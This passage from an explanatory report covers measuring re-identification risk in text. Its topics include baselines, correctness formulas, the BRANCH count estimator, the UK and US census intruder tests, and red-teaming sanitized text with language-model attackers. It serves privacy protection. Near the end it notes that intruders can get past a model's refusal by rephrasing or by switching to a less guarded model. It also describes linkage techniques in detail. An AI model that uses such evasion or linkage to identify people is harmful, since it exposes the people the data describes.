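| Always guessing "man" | 700 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 70% |
| Model that reads the posts | 680 of 700 | 220 of 300 | 90% |

The model identifies the writer's sex correctly 90% of the time, but guessing "male" for everyone without reading the posts would be right 70% of the time. The posts therefore added 20 percentage points overall. Accuracy for women rose from zero to 73%, while accuracy for men fell by 3 points. People who differ from the majority are the most exposed, which is why the Census Bureau's researchers reported on minorities separately.

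Now suppose the model also names the right city for 60% of the users, and the most common city accounts for only 5% of them. The model is much less accurate on city than on sex, but the posts have raised its accuracy on city 55 percentage points above what it would get by always guessing the most common one.

Agencies already make this kind of comparison when they publish totals for businesses, because a competitor might use an industry's total turnover to estimate a firm's share. Under the (p,q) rule, as Hundepool and colleagues call it, an agency assumes that outsiders can already estimate a firm's figure to within q per cent. It then calculates that they could estimate the figure to within p per cent after publication, and treats the total as confidential if the improvement is too great. The agency measures the improvement by the ratio p/q, and a lower ratio means that outsiders have learned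 more.

Applying the same idea to the forum changes the ranking. For sex, the error rate falls from 30% to 10%, a ratio of 0.33. For city, it falls from 95% to 40%, a ratio of 0.42. By this measure, the posts revealed slightly more about sex, although they raised accuracy by far fewer percentage points. Researchers should report both the model's accuracy and the baseline so that readers can make either comparison.

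The choice of baseline can determine whether there seems to be a leak. Francis and Wagner discuss a study in which researchers took a model that calculates doses of the drug warfarin and used it in reverse to guess patients' genetic markers. The guesses were 22% more accurate than guesses from the published frequencies of the markers. But they were only 3% more accurate for patients whose records had trained the model than for patients whose records had not. Francis and Wagner argue that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of people who are not in it, so they use the accuracy for the second group as the baseline, which makes the leak negligible.

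For text, the equivalent baseline is the best guess an intruder could make without reading what the person wrote. The forum's name alone may suggest a city, and other people's posts may suggest an occupation.

A fair baseline also includes what the intruder already knows about the target. Francis and Wagner criticise a study that reported recovering people's movements from aggregated phone data with 73 to 91% accuracy, because it assumed that the intruder knew where each person lived and worked. If people spend about 18 hours a day in those two places, that knowledge alone is enough to locate them 75% of the time. Similarly, a chatbot company that already has a customer's billing address in Lagos learns nothing new when its model infers that she lives in Nigeria.

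Zaman and Garimella published a baseline, the score for always guessing the most common answer. Subtracting it from the model's score leaves 0.60 for country, 0.28 for age bracket and 0.24 for gender. The model scored much higher on gender than on age, but its gain over the baseline was slightly larger for age. These differences are approximate because F1 is not a plain percentage of correct guesses, and part of the gain for country may come from the language of the messages. Tsaprazlis and colleagues also compared their models with chance when they tested transcribed speech.

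Staab and colleagues reported a raw accuracy of 85.5% for GPT-4, averaged over traits that differ greatly in how easy they are to guess without reading the text. A guess based only on the make-up of the sample could often get a writer's sex right, because there are few possible answers, but would rarely get the city right.

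## How can anyone count the people a text might describe?

Each correct guess at a writer's age, job or town narrows the set of people who could have written the text. To judge the combined risk from these guesses, a publisher needs to estimate how many people remain. Agencies have methods for doing this with tables, and researchers have tried to adapt them to prose.

### How agencies measure the risk

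*Microdata*, the sdcTools handbook chapter on individual records, uses the key as its basic unit. A key is one combination of values on the indirect identifiers, such as a female vet aged 58 in Aldery. If F people in the population share a key, an intruder who links a record to one of them has a 1/F chance of choosing the right person. Someone whose key nobody else shares is called a population unique and has a risk of 1.

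An agency with a full census can look up F. Most microdata come from surveys, though, and a survey shows only how many people in the sample share the key. IHSN's *Measuring the disclosure risk*, a guide for survey producers, gives the example of a file of 2,500 people that contains 34 ten-year-old boys who have never married and one married 13-year-old boy. The married boy is a sample unique, but the survey does not show whether he is also a population unique, because it does not count married 13-year-old boys outside the sample.

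The simplest response is to set a threshold. Statistics Netherlands developed software that flags every key occurring less often than a threshold the agency chooses, and the agency then merges categories or blanks values until the key is common enough. Applying the threshold to the sample protects many people needlessly, since someone who is rare in a sample of 2,500 may share a key with thousands of others in the country. Agencies can instead estimate F with a statistical model and protect only the records whose estimated risk is too high. The estimated risks of all records add up to the expected number of correct matches in the file.

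These calculations assume the intruder has a complete, error-free register of the population, including names. Few intruders have one, so the true risk is usually lower than the calculated risk.

### The chance that a match is right

Publishers of samples sometimes argue that sampling protects people, because a record that matches one person could always belong to someone else. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) test this defence in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. They imagine an insurer that releases records on 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds one record that matches an employee's sex, birth date, postal code and breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer replies that the record might belong to any of its 99,000 other customers. The strength of that reply depends on how many people share this combination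 of details.

Suppose that a population has n people and that each has a probability p of fitting the description. We know that at least one person fits, because the record exists. If nobody else does, the match is certainly right. If one other person does, an intruder choosing at random is right half the time, and if two others do, a third of the time. Averaging over every possible number of others gives what Rocher and colleagues call correctness:

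correctness = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

The expected number of matching people in the population is np. When np is large, correctness is almost exactly 1/(np), which is the agencies' 1/F with the count F replaced by an estimate. When np is far below 1, correctness approaches 1.

Rocher and colleagues estimated p by fitting a statistical model to whatever records were available. The model learns how common each value is and how values go together, so it can estimate the frequency of a combination that doesn't appear in those records. They tested it on 210 populations built from censuses and surveys. When the model was trained on 1% of the American data, about one in twenty of the records it gave more than a 95% chance of being unique were not unique.

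Rocher and colleagues also applied the method to Sweeney's identification of Governor Weld. A man who wasn't registered to vote could have shared Weld's birth date and postal code without appearing on her voter list. The researchers estimated a 58% chance that Weld was unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right record. The second figure would have been 99.8% if the medical records had also included his number of children, which was five.

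### Why the limit is often five people

Krčo and colleagues apply the formula in RAT-Bench and count a person as re-identified when correctness exceeds 0.2. An intruder with five equally good candidates has a one-in-five chance of choosing correctly. In the formula, correctness drops to 0.2 when the expected number of matches is just under five.

The number five comes from custom. In *De-identifying a public use microdata file*, El Emam, Paton and colleagues (2011) describe a "cell size of five" rule that holders of health data used mostly when they trusted the recipient. For a file of Canadian hospital discharges that anyone could obtain, they chose a limit between 0.04 and 0.05, which requires 20 to 25 matching people. Krčo and colleagues cite health and privacy authorities, including Singapore's, that recommend five for releases outside an organisation. They also call 0.2 (one in five)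 a fairly lenient limit, and note that the United Nations' humanitarian office accepts no more than 0.05. *A proposed de-identification framework for a cohort of children* reports that Ontario's privacy commissioner suggests a sliding scale, from 0.1 where disclosure would invade privacy only slightly to 0.05 where the invasion would be serious.

Setting any such limit also requires choosing a population. Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) had to replace RAT-Bench's American census data when they adapted it to Malaysia in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, because the same combination of ethnicity, job and schooling can be common in one country and rare in another. The most recent Malaysian records they could get were from 2000.

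### Estimating the count for a forum post

RAT-Bench can use the formula because its creators generated the texts from census records, so they knew how common each description was. An ordinary post comes with no such record. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents BRANCH, a method that has a language model estimate the number of matching people from its general knowledge of population statistics.

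Suppose that a woman in a town of 40,000 posts on a forum under an invented name. She mentions the town, her work as a nurse, her birth in Portugal and her infant twins. BRANCH would handle the post as follows:

1. The model selects the details that population statistics might cover. It would probably keep all four of these and ignore a complaint about the coffee on the ward.
2. It puts them in an order that suits the available statistics. Zheng and colleagues point out that the share of women among technology workers is easier to find than the share of technology workers among women.
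3. It decides which earlier details affect each later one. Perhaps only 1% of the town's residents were born in Portugal, but 3% of its nurses were, because the hospital recruited there. The model should then use the figure for nurses.
4. It turns each detail into a query, such as the percentage of the town's nurses who were born in Portugal, and estimates the answer. It can split a hard query into parts. If it has little confidence in an answer, it drops one of the conditions and tries again.
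5. A short program multiplies the results.

With invented percentages, the calculation looks like this:

| Detail | Share | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | | 40,000 |
| Nurse | 1.5% of residents | 600 |
| Born in Portugal | 3% of those nurses | 18 |
| Has infant twins | 2% of those 18 | 0.36 |

The expected count can be below one because it is an average over many imaginary towns with these percentages, most of which would have no such nurse. The post shows that this town has at least one. There is a 70% chance that she is the only one and a 25% chance that there is exactly one other. Putting n = 40,000 and p = 0.000009 into the formula gives a correctness of about 0.84.

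If she leaves out the twins, the expected count rises to 18 and correctness falls to about 0.06, well below the usual limit of 0.2 but slightly above the stricter 0.05. If she writes "young children" instead, and a fifth of the 18 have young children, the expected count is 3.6 and correctness is 0.27, which is still too high. Zheng and colleagues have this kind of use in mind, and compare BRANCH to the meters that rate a password's strength as someone types it.

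### How good the estimates are

Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH on 220 documents, made up of 130 real Reddit posts, 50 synthetic posts and 40 conversations between people and chatbots. The texts averaged 139 words and four personal details. For each text, annotators listed the details, worked out the dependencies by hand, looked up the statistics and calculated a reference count. The counts ranged from 1 person to 56 million. To check the annotators' method, the researchers applied it to 100 groups whose sizes they knew from census or university records, and the results were off by 22% on average.

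On the test documents, BRANCH running on OpenAI's o3-mini came within a factor of five of the reference count 73% of the time. The same model using ordinary step-by-step reasoning did so 59% of the time. The gap was widest for texts with four or more details, where ordinary reasoning tended to ignore dependencies between them. In one case, the model multiplied by the general rate of social anxiety, 10%, for a writer who had also mentioned being autistic, although the rate among autistic people was closer to 50%.

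A factor of five is a generous margin. If 18 people match, any estimate between 3.6 and 90 passes, which gives a correctness anywhere from 0.27 to 0.01. The writer would have reason to change her post at 0.27 but not at 0.01. The test was also easier than real use, because the models received the annotators' list of personal details with each text and did not have to find the details themselves.

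Large overestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a risky post look safe. Averaged over o3-mini and GPT-4o, BRANCH made them in 12% of cases and ordinary reasoning in 28%. In the worst example Zheng and colleagues give, ordinary reasoning estimated that a post fitted 2.5 million people when it fitted one. All of BRANCH's errors came from poor estimates of a percentage or a poor choice of details.

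Repeating the calculation can help identify bad estimates. When the researchers used GPT-4o to run BRANCH five times on each Reddit post in the test set, the average count was within the margin for 86% of the posts whose estimates varied little, but only 49% of those whose estimates varied a lot. A cautious tool could show the writer the whole range of estimates.

### Rewriting a question before sending it

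Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, apply a simplified version of BRANCH to questions for chatbots. A small model that the user trusts rewrites a question to remove personal details, sends it to a stronger model run by an outside company, and adapts the answer to the original question. They tuned the small model's instructions on 166 real questions in which people had disclosed something about themselves, rewarding good answers and high estimated counts of matching people. The reward grew with the logarithm of the count, so that an increase from 1,000 to 100,000 people still mattered on a scale that ran to 400 million, their rough estimate of the number of English speakers.

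They tested six small models on a separate set of questions. Llama-3.2-3B had the best result, with answer quality rising from 54 to 67 out of 100 and leakage of direct identifiers falling from 29 to 11. Leakage got worse in four of the other five models, which the tuning's lack of a penalty for leakage may help explain. The score for the count barely changed in most models, and in several it was already around 95 out of 100 before tuning.

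Those high scores may partly come from how the estimator treats missing information. If it finds no detail it can estimate, it defaults to the full 400 million. A question with nothing personal in it therefore gets the highest score. A question with a detail too unusual for any statistic to cover could get the same score, even though such details may be the most identifying. Li and colleagues suggest that this default may explain why the scores were so stable, but they did not measure how often it applied. They also did not check their counts against real population figures.

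### What the count leaves out

The invented vet's interview shows how an estimate can fail. A model could reasonably estimate how many vets in their fifties or sixties work in farming towns and have had depression, but it would find no statistics for the flood at her surgery. It may report dozens or hundreds of matching people if it ignores the flood, but it will report one if it assumes the flood happened to only one vet.

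Either answer could be right, depending on the reader. Zheng and colleagues interpret a count of one as a warning about people, such as the writer's friends, who know of the event and know somebody who fits the other details. They say it doesn't mean that anyone on the internet could name the writer. For a stranger who has never heard of the flood, the larger number is closer to the truth, at least until a search agent finds the flood in a local newspaper.

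A reader's private knowledge can also shrink the population. Suppose the nurse leaves out her twins but complains about a broken lift, and a colleague recognises the ward, where thirty nurses work. If 3% of nurses are from Portugal, then for the colleague n = 30, p = 0.03 and correctness is 0.67, compared with 0.06 for a reader who knows only the town. The writer would see the danger only if she thought of the lift as a personal detail, and no list of indirect identifiers includes it.

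Writing style can identify people without describing them. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) mentions a patient record in which the style of one sentence reveals which doctor wrote it. BRANCH has no query for this because nobody publishes the percentage of vets who use a phrase like "that tired". The error rates that Tsaprazlis and colleagues found for transcribed speech suggest that style alone is weak evidence, but it could still help an intruder who has narrowed the candidates to 18 and has a writing sample from each.

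### Why long texts run out of matches

The nurse went from 40,000 possible people to fewer than one in three steps. Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, showed that something similar happens even when every detail is very vague. Suppose that each detail reveals only which half of the population a person belongs to, and that the details are unrelated to one another. After d details, the expected number of people with any particular combination is the population divided by 2^d. Aggarwal worked out the probability that a combination which fits one person also fits at least one more. For 300 million people, about the population of the United States at the time, the formula gives these values:

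| Number of details | Expected people per combination | Chance that someone else matches |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.9 | 99.9% |
| 28 | 1.1 | 46% |
| 30 | 0.28 | 13% |
| 35 | 0.009 | 0.4% |

A larger population helps very little. With six billion people, the same collapse comes four or five details later.

Real details overlap, which slows the decline. Someone who works nights in a hospital is probably not a farmer, so also learning that they don't farm rules out fewer people than an unrelated fact would. But most details in a text rule out far more than half of the remaining people. Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. Aggarwal concluded that the holder of a file with many potentially identifying columns must either suppress most of the data or give up the desired level of anonymity.

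An hour-long interview easily contains more than 30 facts about the speaker, so an accurate count of the people who fit the whole transcript will nearly always be one and is hardly worth calculating. The count is more useful for short posts and single questions, or for deciding which of several details to cut first.

### Documents with a guaranteed minimum

Some researchers have tried to guarantee a minimum number of matches instead of estimating how many there are. *Efficient Techniques for Document Sanitization* (2008) made an early proposal, called K-safety. It assumes that the publisher has a database of people or other things to protect, with the terms associated with each. A document is K-safe if any terms in it that relate to a protected person also fit at least K others in the database. The publisher deletes terms until the document meets this condition. The guarantee holds only if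 the intruder knows nothing beyond the database.

*C-sanitized* replaced the database with a measure of how strongly each term in a document is associated with the protected person on the web, and masked the terms whose association exceeded a limit. The web covers far more of what an intruder might know, but the limit no longer shows how many people could fit the text. Later work, which Papadopoulou (2023) summarises, returned to k-anonymity by assuming what an intruder knows and then searching for the best set of words to mask.

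More recent methods use a trained model as the intruder. In *Evaluating the disclosure risk of anonymized documents* (2024), Manzanares-Salor, Sánchez and Lison proposed measuring how often a text classifier can link anonymised documents to the right people. Manzanares-Salor and Sánchez have since turned this attack into a redaction method, listed in the survey by Deußer and colleagues. The method masks the words that contribute most to identifying the person, so it can remove a revealing word that belongs to no standard category.

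A classifier of this kind needs a list of candidates and some background text about each. Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Deanonymisation risk* (2025), a slide presentation, makes the basic objection that computing k-anonymity requires the full data set and the intruder's background knowledge. For free text, both are available only in artificial tasks, such as identifying famous twentieth-century actors from their Wikipedia pages. A publisher with interviews of rural vets has no comparable list. BRANCH doesn't need one, but it provides only an estimate, with no guarantee.

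*Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) suggests having a language model guess the missing words many times and counting the clearly different guesses, which is easier than counting people. The paper reports only initial results, and many possible wordings could all describe one person.

Lison and Anderson count the documents that contain a given phrase. They consider an intruder who has the original collection, such as a hospital's patient records, and searches it for phrases from a de-identified copy. In a collection of 13,759 European court judgments, 93% of the index entries for eight-word phrases pointed to a single judgment, so almost any phrase that long would identify its source. Their program finds every phrase, and every combination of up to three phrases, that occurs in fewer than k documents, with k set at 2 or 5. A language model rewords the rare phrases, and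 the program checks again until none remain. When the same model rewrote the whole text without a list of rare phrases, it removed only 40 to 50% of the links from single phrases to the original documents. The targeted method removed far more and kept the meaning largely intact. Because the meaning survives, an intruder with the original collection can still find the source by comparing what the documents mean.

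## Who is the intruder, and how can a publisher test for one?

Lison and Anderson's rewording protects a patient record against an intruder who searches for its phrases, but not against one who compares meanings. Any estimate of risk depends on assumptions about who the intruder is, what they already know and which tools they use. Agencies now write these assumptions down, and some have tested them by attacking their own data.

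### Describing an attack in advance

In *Scenarios of Attack* (1999), Elliot and Dale advised agencies to start with an intruder's motive, means and opportunity. The agency then asks what the intruder hopes to learn and whether there is an easier way to learn it. It also considers how far the intruder's information would differ from the released data because of errors, delays or different categories. It uses the answers to work out which details the intruder could match on, how likely an attempt is to happen and to succeed, and what harm would follow.

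Suppose a farmer has fallen out with the invented vet over a bill and wants to show that she is unfit to work. Her interview is in a public archive, so he has the opportunity. His means are a web browser and his memory of the flood. He could more easily ask her neighbours how she has been, which makes an attack on the archive less likely. If he does search it, he will look for the flood, the father and the closed market.

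An agency can work out the matching details for a table by comparing its columns with those of registers and commercial databases, but the matching details in an interview depend on what this farmer remembers. The publisher therefore has to start by considering who might look and what each of them knows.

### Is the target known to be in the file?

Health data specialists such as El Emam use three standard models of an intruder. Each is named after a profession, but the name refers to what the intruder knows and wants. In the formulas, f is the number of records in the file that share the target's indirect identifiers, and F, as before, is the number of people in the population who share them.

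- A "prosecutor" is looking for one particular person and knows that this person is in the file. The chance of picking the right record is 1/f.
- A "journalist" wants to name anyone at all, perhaps to embarrass the publisher, and does not know who took part. The chance that a match is right is 1/F.
- A "marketer" wants to match as many records as possible and tolerates mistakes. The risk is the expected share of correct matches across the whole file, which is the sum of f/F over all groups, divided by the number of records.

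Here is how the models rate an invented file of 20 records:

| Group | f | F | Prosecutor (1/f) | Journalist (1/F) | Marketer's expected correct matches (f/F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female vets in their fifties | 2 | 10 | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Male vets in their fifties | 8 | 16 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0.5 |
| Farmers in their fifties | 10 | 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |

The marketer can expect 0.8 correct matches in 20 records, or 4%. A publisher with a limit of 20% could release this file if the journalist were the worst threat, but not if a prosecutor might read it. The female vets' risk is five times higher when the intruder knows that the target took part.

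It is easier to keep participation secret in a survey of thousands than in a village history project, where interviewees tell their friends and the researcher's car is parked outside their houses. If a hospital released notes on all its patients, anyone who knew that a person had been treated there would be in the prosecutor's position. Li, by contrast, had no list of the scientists Anthropic had interviewed, and so worked as a journalist would.

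### Eighteen intruders and the 2011 UK census

The best-documented test with human intruders followed a dispute over abortion statistics. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, asked the UK Department of Health for detailed figures, and the department withheld counts below ten. The High Court ruled in 2011 that the figures were not personal data, largely because the department lacked practical evidence that anyone could identify the women. In 2012 the Information Commissioner's Office recommended that publishers try to identify people in their own data as part of assessing the risk.

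Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013), in *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*, describe how the ONS ran an intruder test on draft census tables. The tables were still secret, so the intruders had to come from inside the ONS. The eighteen intruders ranged from administrative officers to directors and included one outside contractor. Only two had much experience of disclosure control.

Each intruder chose an area, usually their own, and received detailed tables for it from a set of 89. They had about three and a half hours, a guide to finding people online, and up to £50 for paid websites. One laptop held the tables and another had unrestricted internet access. The ONS had already swapped some households between areas, so a count of one in a table might represent someone who lived in the area or a similar person from another area.

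The intruders made more than 50 claims to have found someone, with up to eight from one person and none from two. To check a claim, the researchers traced the table cell back to the scanned census form and compared the name and address. Tudor and colleagues do not give an overall success rate, but their breakdowns imply that about 45% of the claims were right. Confidence was an imperfect guide:

| How sure the intruder was | Share of claims that were right |
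|---|---|
| 80% or more | 47% |
| 60–79% | 67% |
| 40–59% | 38% |
| 20–39% | 11% |
| Under 20% | None |

The lower figure in the top row may be due to chance, since each row covers few claims. Claims about the intruder's own household or family were right 61% of the time, and claims about neighbours 36%. Some people failed to find themselves because they had forgotten what they had put on the form. Intruders then inferred something new about the person in only a tiny number of cases, and some of those inferences were wrong.

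UK policy required "sufficient uncertainty" about any apparent disclosure. Tudor and colleagues took this to mean, at a minimum, that most claims should be wrong, and the tables met that standard. It is a lenient standard, since a stalker who is right 45% of the time has learned a good deal. However, most of these intruders were looking for people they already knew well.

Only one claim came from linking the tables to information found online, and it was wrong. Web sources had been more useful in an earlier test of reoffending data from the Ministry of Justice. Students matched the profile of an offender named on a local news website, and the ministry then released less detail. Searching for scattered facts and comparing them is slow for a person with one afternoon, but search agents do it easily, so the failure of web searches in 2011 is weak evidence about intruders now.

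The result also depended on doubt that the ONS had deliberately created by swapping records between neighbours. An interview with the names removed has had no such swaps, so if the farmer finds a vet whose surgery flooded in the year she took over from her father, he has little reason to think that the speaker is someone else.

### Reconstructing the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau also protected its 2010 tables partly by swapping households, but it tested them with a very different attacker. Its researchers used a computer to reconstruct individual records from the published tables. For example, if the tables for one block show a man and two women, that the women are 34 and 71, and that the only resident over 65 is Hispanic, then the block must contain a Hispanic woman of 71, although no table lists her. The Bureau treated its tables as a huge set of such constraints and looked for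 records that satisfied them all.

This produced about 309 million records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Of these, 46% matched a record in the confidential census file on all five details, or 71% if the age could be wrong by a year. The researchers then linked the records to commercial databases that contained names, addresses, ages and sexes. They attached names to about 138 million records and confirmed 52 million of these (about 38%) against the confidential file, which amounts to 17% of the population.

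Ruggles and Van Riper (2022) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the Bureau had no control group. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random ages and sexes, then checked whether further random combinations of age and sex matched anyone on the blocks, and 52.6% did. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, so this method comes close to the Bureau's 46% without any reconstruction.

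The Bureau's researchers answered in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They showed that if ages are grouped into 38 bands, only one set of records fits the published tables for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can verify this from the tables alone, but someone who guesses cannot tell which guesses are right. The random method also cannot explain the 95% precision the researchers reached for some people outside their block's majority.

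So chance can explain much of the original 46%, but not the later findings. The 17% is harder to interpret because many of the confirmed people belonged to their block's majority, so a guess would also have been right about them.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the US Census Bureau reached opposite conclusions about tables with similar protection, partly because they chose different attackers. The ONS used people with local knowledge who read tables one at a time. It also left out many similar tables, which made it harder to learn about someone by comparing them. The Bureau's attacker had no personal knowledge of anyone but could compare all the tables. Language models have some of both abilities, since they can compare many documents and look up local facts.

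### The motivated intruder test

UK regulators and the tribunal that hears information rights appeals use a standard attacker called the motivated intruder. The ICO describes this intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and has access to resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents. The intruder may also question people who know the target, or advertise for information. Examples include investigative journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and researchers who want to expose a weakness. For especially valuable data, a publisher should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to break the law.

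The ICO's list of obvious sources includes church records, local newspapers, social media and now generative AI chatbots. This addition makes the "reasonably competent" standard less stable, because the standard excluded specialist skills in 2012 but a chatbot can supply some of those skills to anyone. The ICO also tells publishers to take a method more seriously as it becomes more feasible and cost-effective. The search agents that Thees and colleagues tested on location data cost about two dollars per attempt, which an ordinary person can easily afford.

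The ICO advises publishers to consider recorded facts before personal knowledge, because it is easier to check whether a fact is on record than whether a neighbour knows it. Publishers need a reasonable basis for treating personal knowledge as a significant risk. They have one for the vet's interview, because half the town remembers the flood.

In August 2026 the ICO opened a consultation on more specific advice for researchers (*Consultation on draft guidance about anonymisation, pseudonymisation and research*, 2026). *ICO consults on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (Leiu, 2026) reports that the draft specifically covers free text, which may identify someone even after a publisher has removed the direct identifiers. The draft also points out the limits of relying only on machine learning tools to remove identifiers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO launches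 consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (2026).

The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026. The schedule on the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for "Winter 2026". *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), also from the ICO, was updated on 18 November, but it is a separate document that explains the legal rules for research, not the final version of the August draft. The Information Commission, which took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, will have to finish the guidance.

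European regulators are revising their advice too, and a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), offers two ways to assess risk. In the contextual approach, a publisher considers what each likely recipient could do. In the simplified approach, the publisher ignores differences in recipients' capabilities, which can require more protection than the law does. The EDPB cites a case about a press release in which the EU's highest court took account of investigative journalists, who have better research skills than an average reader. Anyone can read a published interview, so its publisher has no list of recipients to assess, and the simplified approach is more practical. The board also expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper, as LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes.

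### Linking a record, then scoring what it reveals

Neither regulator prescribes a particular experiment for text. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that resembles a prosecutor's attack, in which the intruder knows three facts about a person whose record is in the file and wants to learn the rest.

A language model first splits each original record into single claims, such as "the patient lost her job". The researchers pick three claims at random and reword them, because an intruder would rarely know the exact phrasing. A search program finds the closest match to each claim among the sanitized records and selects the record that matches the most claims. The language model then scores how much of the original record's information the selected record still conveys.

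They tested this on patient descriptions from American medical licensing exam questions and on real ChatGPT conversations. These are the results for the patient descriptions:

| Treatment of the text | Linked to the right record | Original information still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% |
| Microsoft's Azure masking tool | 79% | 74% |
| GPT-4o removes details, then paraphrases | 70% | 67% |
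| GPT-4o guesses traits and removes the clues, three times over | 54% | 47% |
| A trained detector finds personal details and makes them vaguer | 55% | 45% |

The paper's most prominent result is the 74% for the Azure tool, but untouched text scored only 85%, so masking reduced the recoverable information by 11 percentage points. Exam questions also rarely name their patients, which leaves a masking tool little to remove. However, the Azure tool had the same scores before and after masking on the ChatGPT conversations.

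Xin and colleagues also measured how much an intruder could work out from the three known claims without seeing the file. This was 20% for the patients and 35% for the conversations, so most of the recoverable information came from the release. Synthetic patient records made with differential privacy reduced the recoverable information to about 10% or less, but a model answered the exam questions no better with them than with no patient description.

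The score counts all information equally, so a blood pressure reading counts as a leak even if it is the reason for publishing the record. The reading discloses something about a person only if the intruder has linked the record to the right person, which is why the two columns need to be read together. A publisher who tried only to lower the second column would end up deleting the medical information.

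### Counting everyone in the document

Many texts mention several people, as the vet's interview mentions her father. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that counts all of them. It contains 144 European court judgments and 531 synthetic online texts, which together mention 1,712 people. Annotators recorded 7,040 personal details in 15 categories, including name, age, occupation and relationships.

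After a tool has sanitized a document, a language model lists the people it can find and infers what it can about each. It gets full credit for a correct detail and half credit for a vaguer one, such as California instead of Los Angeles. If O is the number of details about a person in the original and A is the attacker's score for that person, the two measures are:

collective protection = 1 − (sum of A) / (sum of O)

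individual protection = the average of (1 − A/O) over all people

Suppose a judgment contains eight details about the applicant and two about a witness. The attacker recovers two of the applicant's details and both of the witness's. Collective protection is 60%, because six of the ten details are safe. Individual protection is 37.5%, the average of 75% for the applicant and zero for the witness. Individual protection gives each person equal weight, so good protection for the main person does not hide the exposure of someone who appears briefly.

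The main experiments used the 144 judgments and 151 of the online texts, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker. The judgments produced these results:

| Method | Direct identifiers fully masked | Applicant's details protected | Everyone's details protected (collective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-entity masking | 99.7% | 38.4% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 told to find and redact listed categories | 100% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
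| Claude Sonnet 4.5 guesses the applicant's traits and removes the clues | 99.0% | 47.2% | 36.2% |

Named-entity masking removed almost every direct identifier, but the attacker could recover two-thirds of the details. The third method concentrates on one person, the applicant, and left the others 11 points less protected on average. The pattern reversed on the short online texts, where the same method with GPT-4.1 protected 79.5% of the author's details and 87.0% of everyone's. This is because the other people in these texts appear mainly through their connection to the author, so changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides Lisa as well.

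These rates do not measure how many people an intruder could name. The attacker gets as much credit for a person's sex, which a random guess would get right half the time, as for a passport number. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that details carry different risks and can identify someone when combined. Their test is most useful for finding people who were overlooked. The publisher can then assess those people's remaining details for identity disclosure.

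### Choosing the test attacker

A publisher running such a test must decide what the intruder knows, which can matter as much as the choice of sanitizer. Xin and colleagues' intruder found the right record in 62% of the Azure-masked cases when given the first three claims from each patient description, and in 82% when given the last three. The first claims usually give age, sex and main complaint, while the last include details such as laboratory results. On unmasked records, it made almost no difference which claims the intruder had. A neighbour is more likely to know a patient's age than her potassium level, so 62% may better estimate a neighbour's success rate, and 82% that of a colleague at the clinic. Publishers should test several kinds of intruder and report each result separately.

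Wording also matters, because an intruder who had the three claims in their original words could recover 89% of the information in the Azure-masked records, compared with 70% when the claims were reworded. An intruder could realistically have the exact wording if the subject has told the same story in a newspaper or on social media.

Neither Xin's intruder nor Oh's had web access, so their results are weak evidence about the risk from a stranger who could look up the vet's flood in a local newspaper. A publisher can measure how much web search helps an attacker by running the same attacker with and without it. If the attacker succeeds only with web search, the publisher can check which public pages it used and remove the details in the text that led to them.

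The attacker should also be a different model from the one that sanitized the text. Some sanitizers use a model to guess personal details and then delete whatever helped it. If the publisher tests the result with the same model, a low score may only show that the sanitizer removed every clue that model can detect, and a different model may still find others.

Oh and colleagues repeated their evaluation with two more attackers, and the ranking of methods hardly changed. But they had also used all three attackers as sanitizers. The main results show no obvious advantage for a sanitizer when the same model attacks its output. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 attacked online texts, it found slightly more in those it had sanitized than in those sanitized by GPT-4.1. That is some reassurance about these models, but a publisher can easily avoid the question by testing with a model that did none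 of the sanitizing.

Refusals can make a text look safer than it is. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tried on 33 scientists gave no name for 22 of them. Some of the 22 may have been impossible to identify, and the agent may have refused to try with others. An intruder can try to get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or switching to a model with weaker safeguards, so a test should count refusals separately from failed attempts. It should also include a model that does not refuse. One option is an open model run on the publisher's own computers, which keeps the unpublished text private.

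A publisher can test only with models that already exist, but later models will also be able to read the text. Stronger models do not improve every attack equally. When Xin and colleagues replaced a small Llama model with GPT-4o to split and score the claims, the recoverable information in the Azure-masked records rose from 74% to 82%. In records sanitized by making personal details vaguer, it fell from 45% to 41%. The two runs used different known facts, so small differences may be due to chance, but a stronger model plausibly gains most where a sanitizer has left many clues.

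A publisher can allow for future models by giving today's attacker an advantage, such as a few extra facts about the target or a shortlist that includes the right name. If an attack nearly succeeds without this help, the text is a poor candidate for public release.

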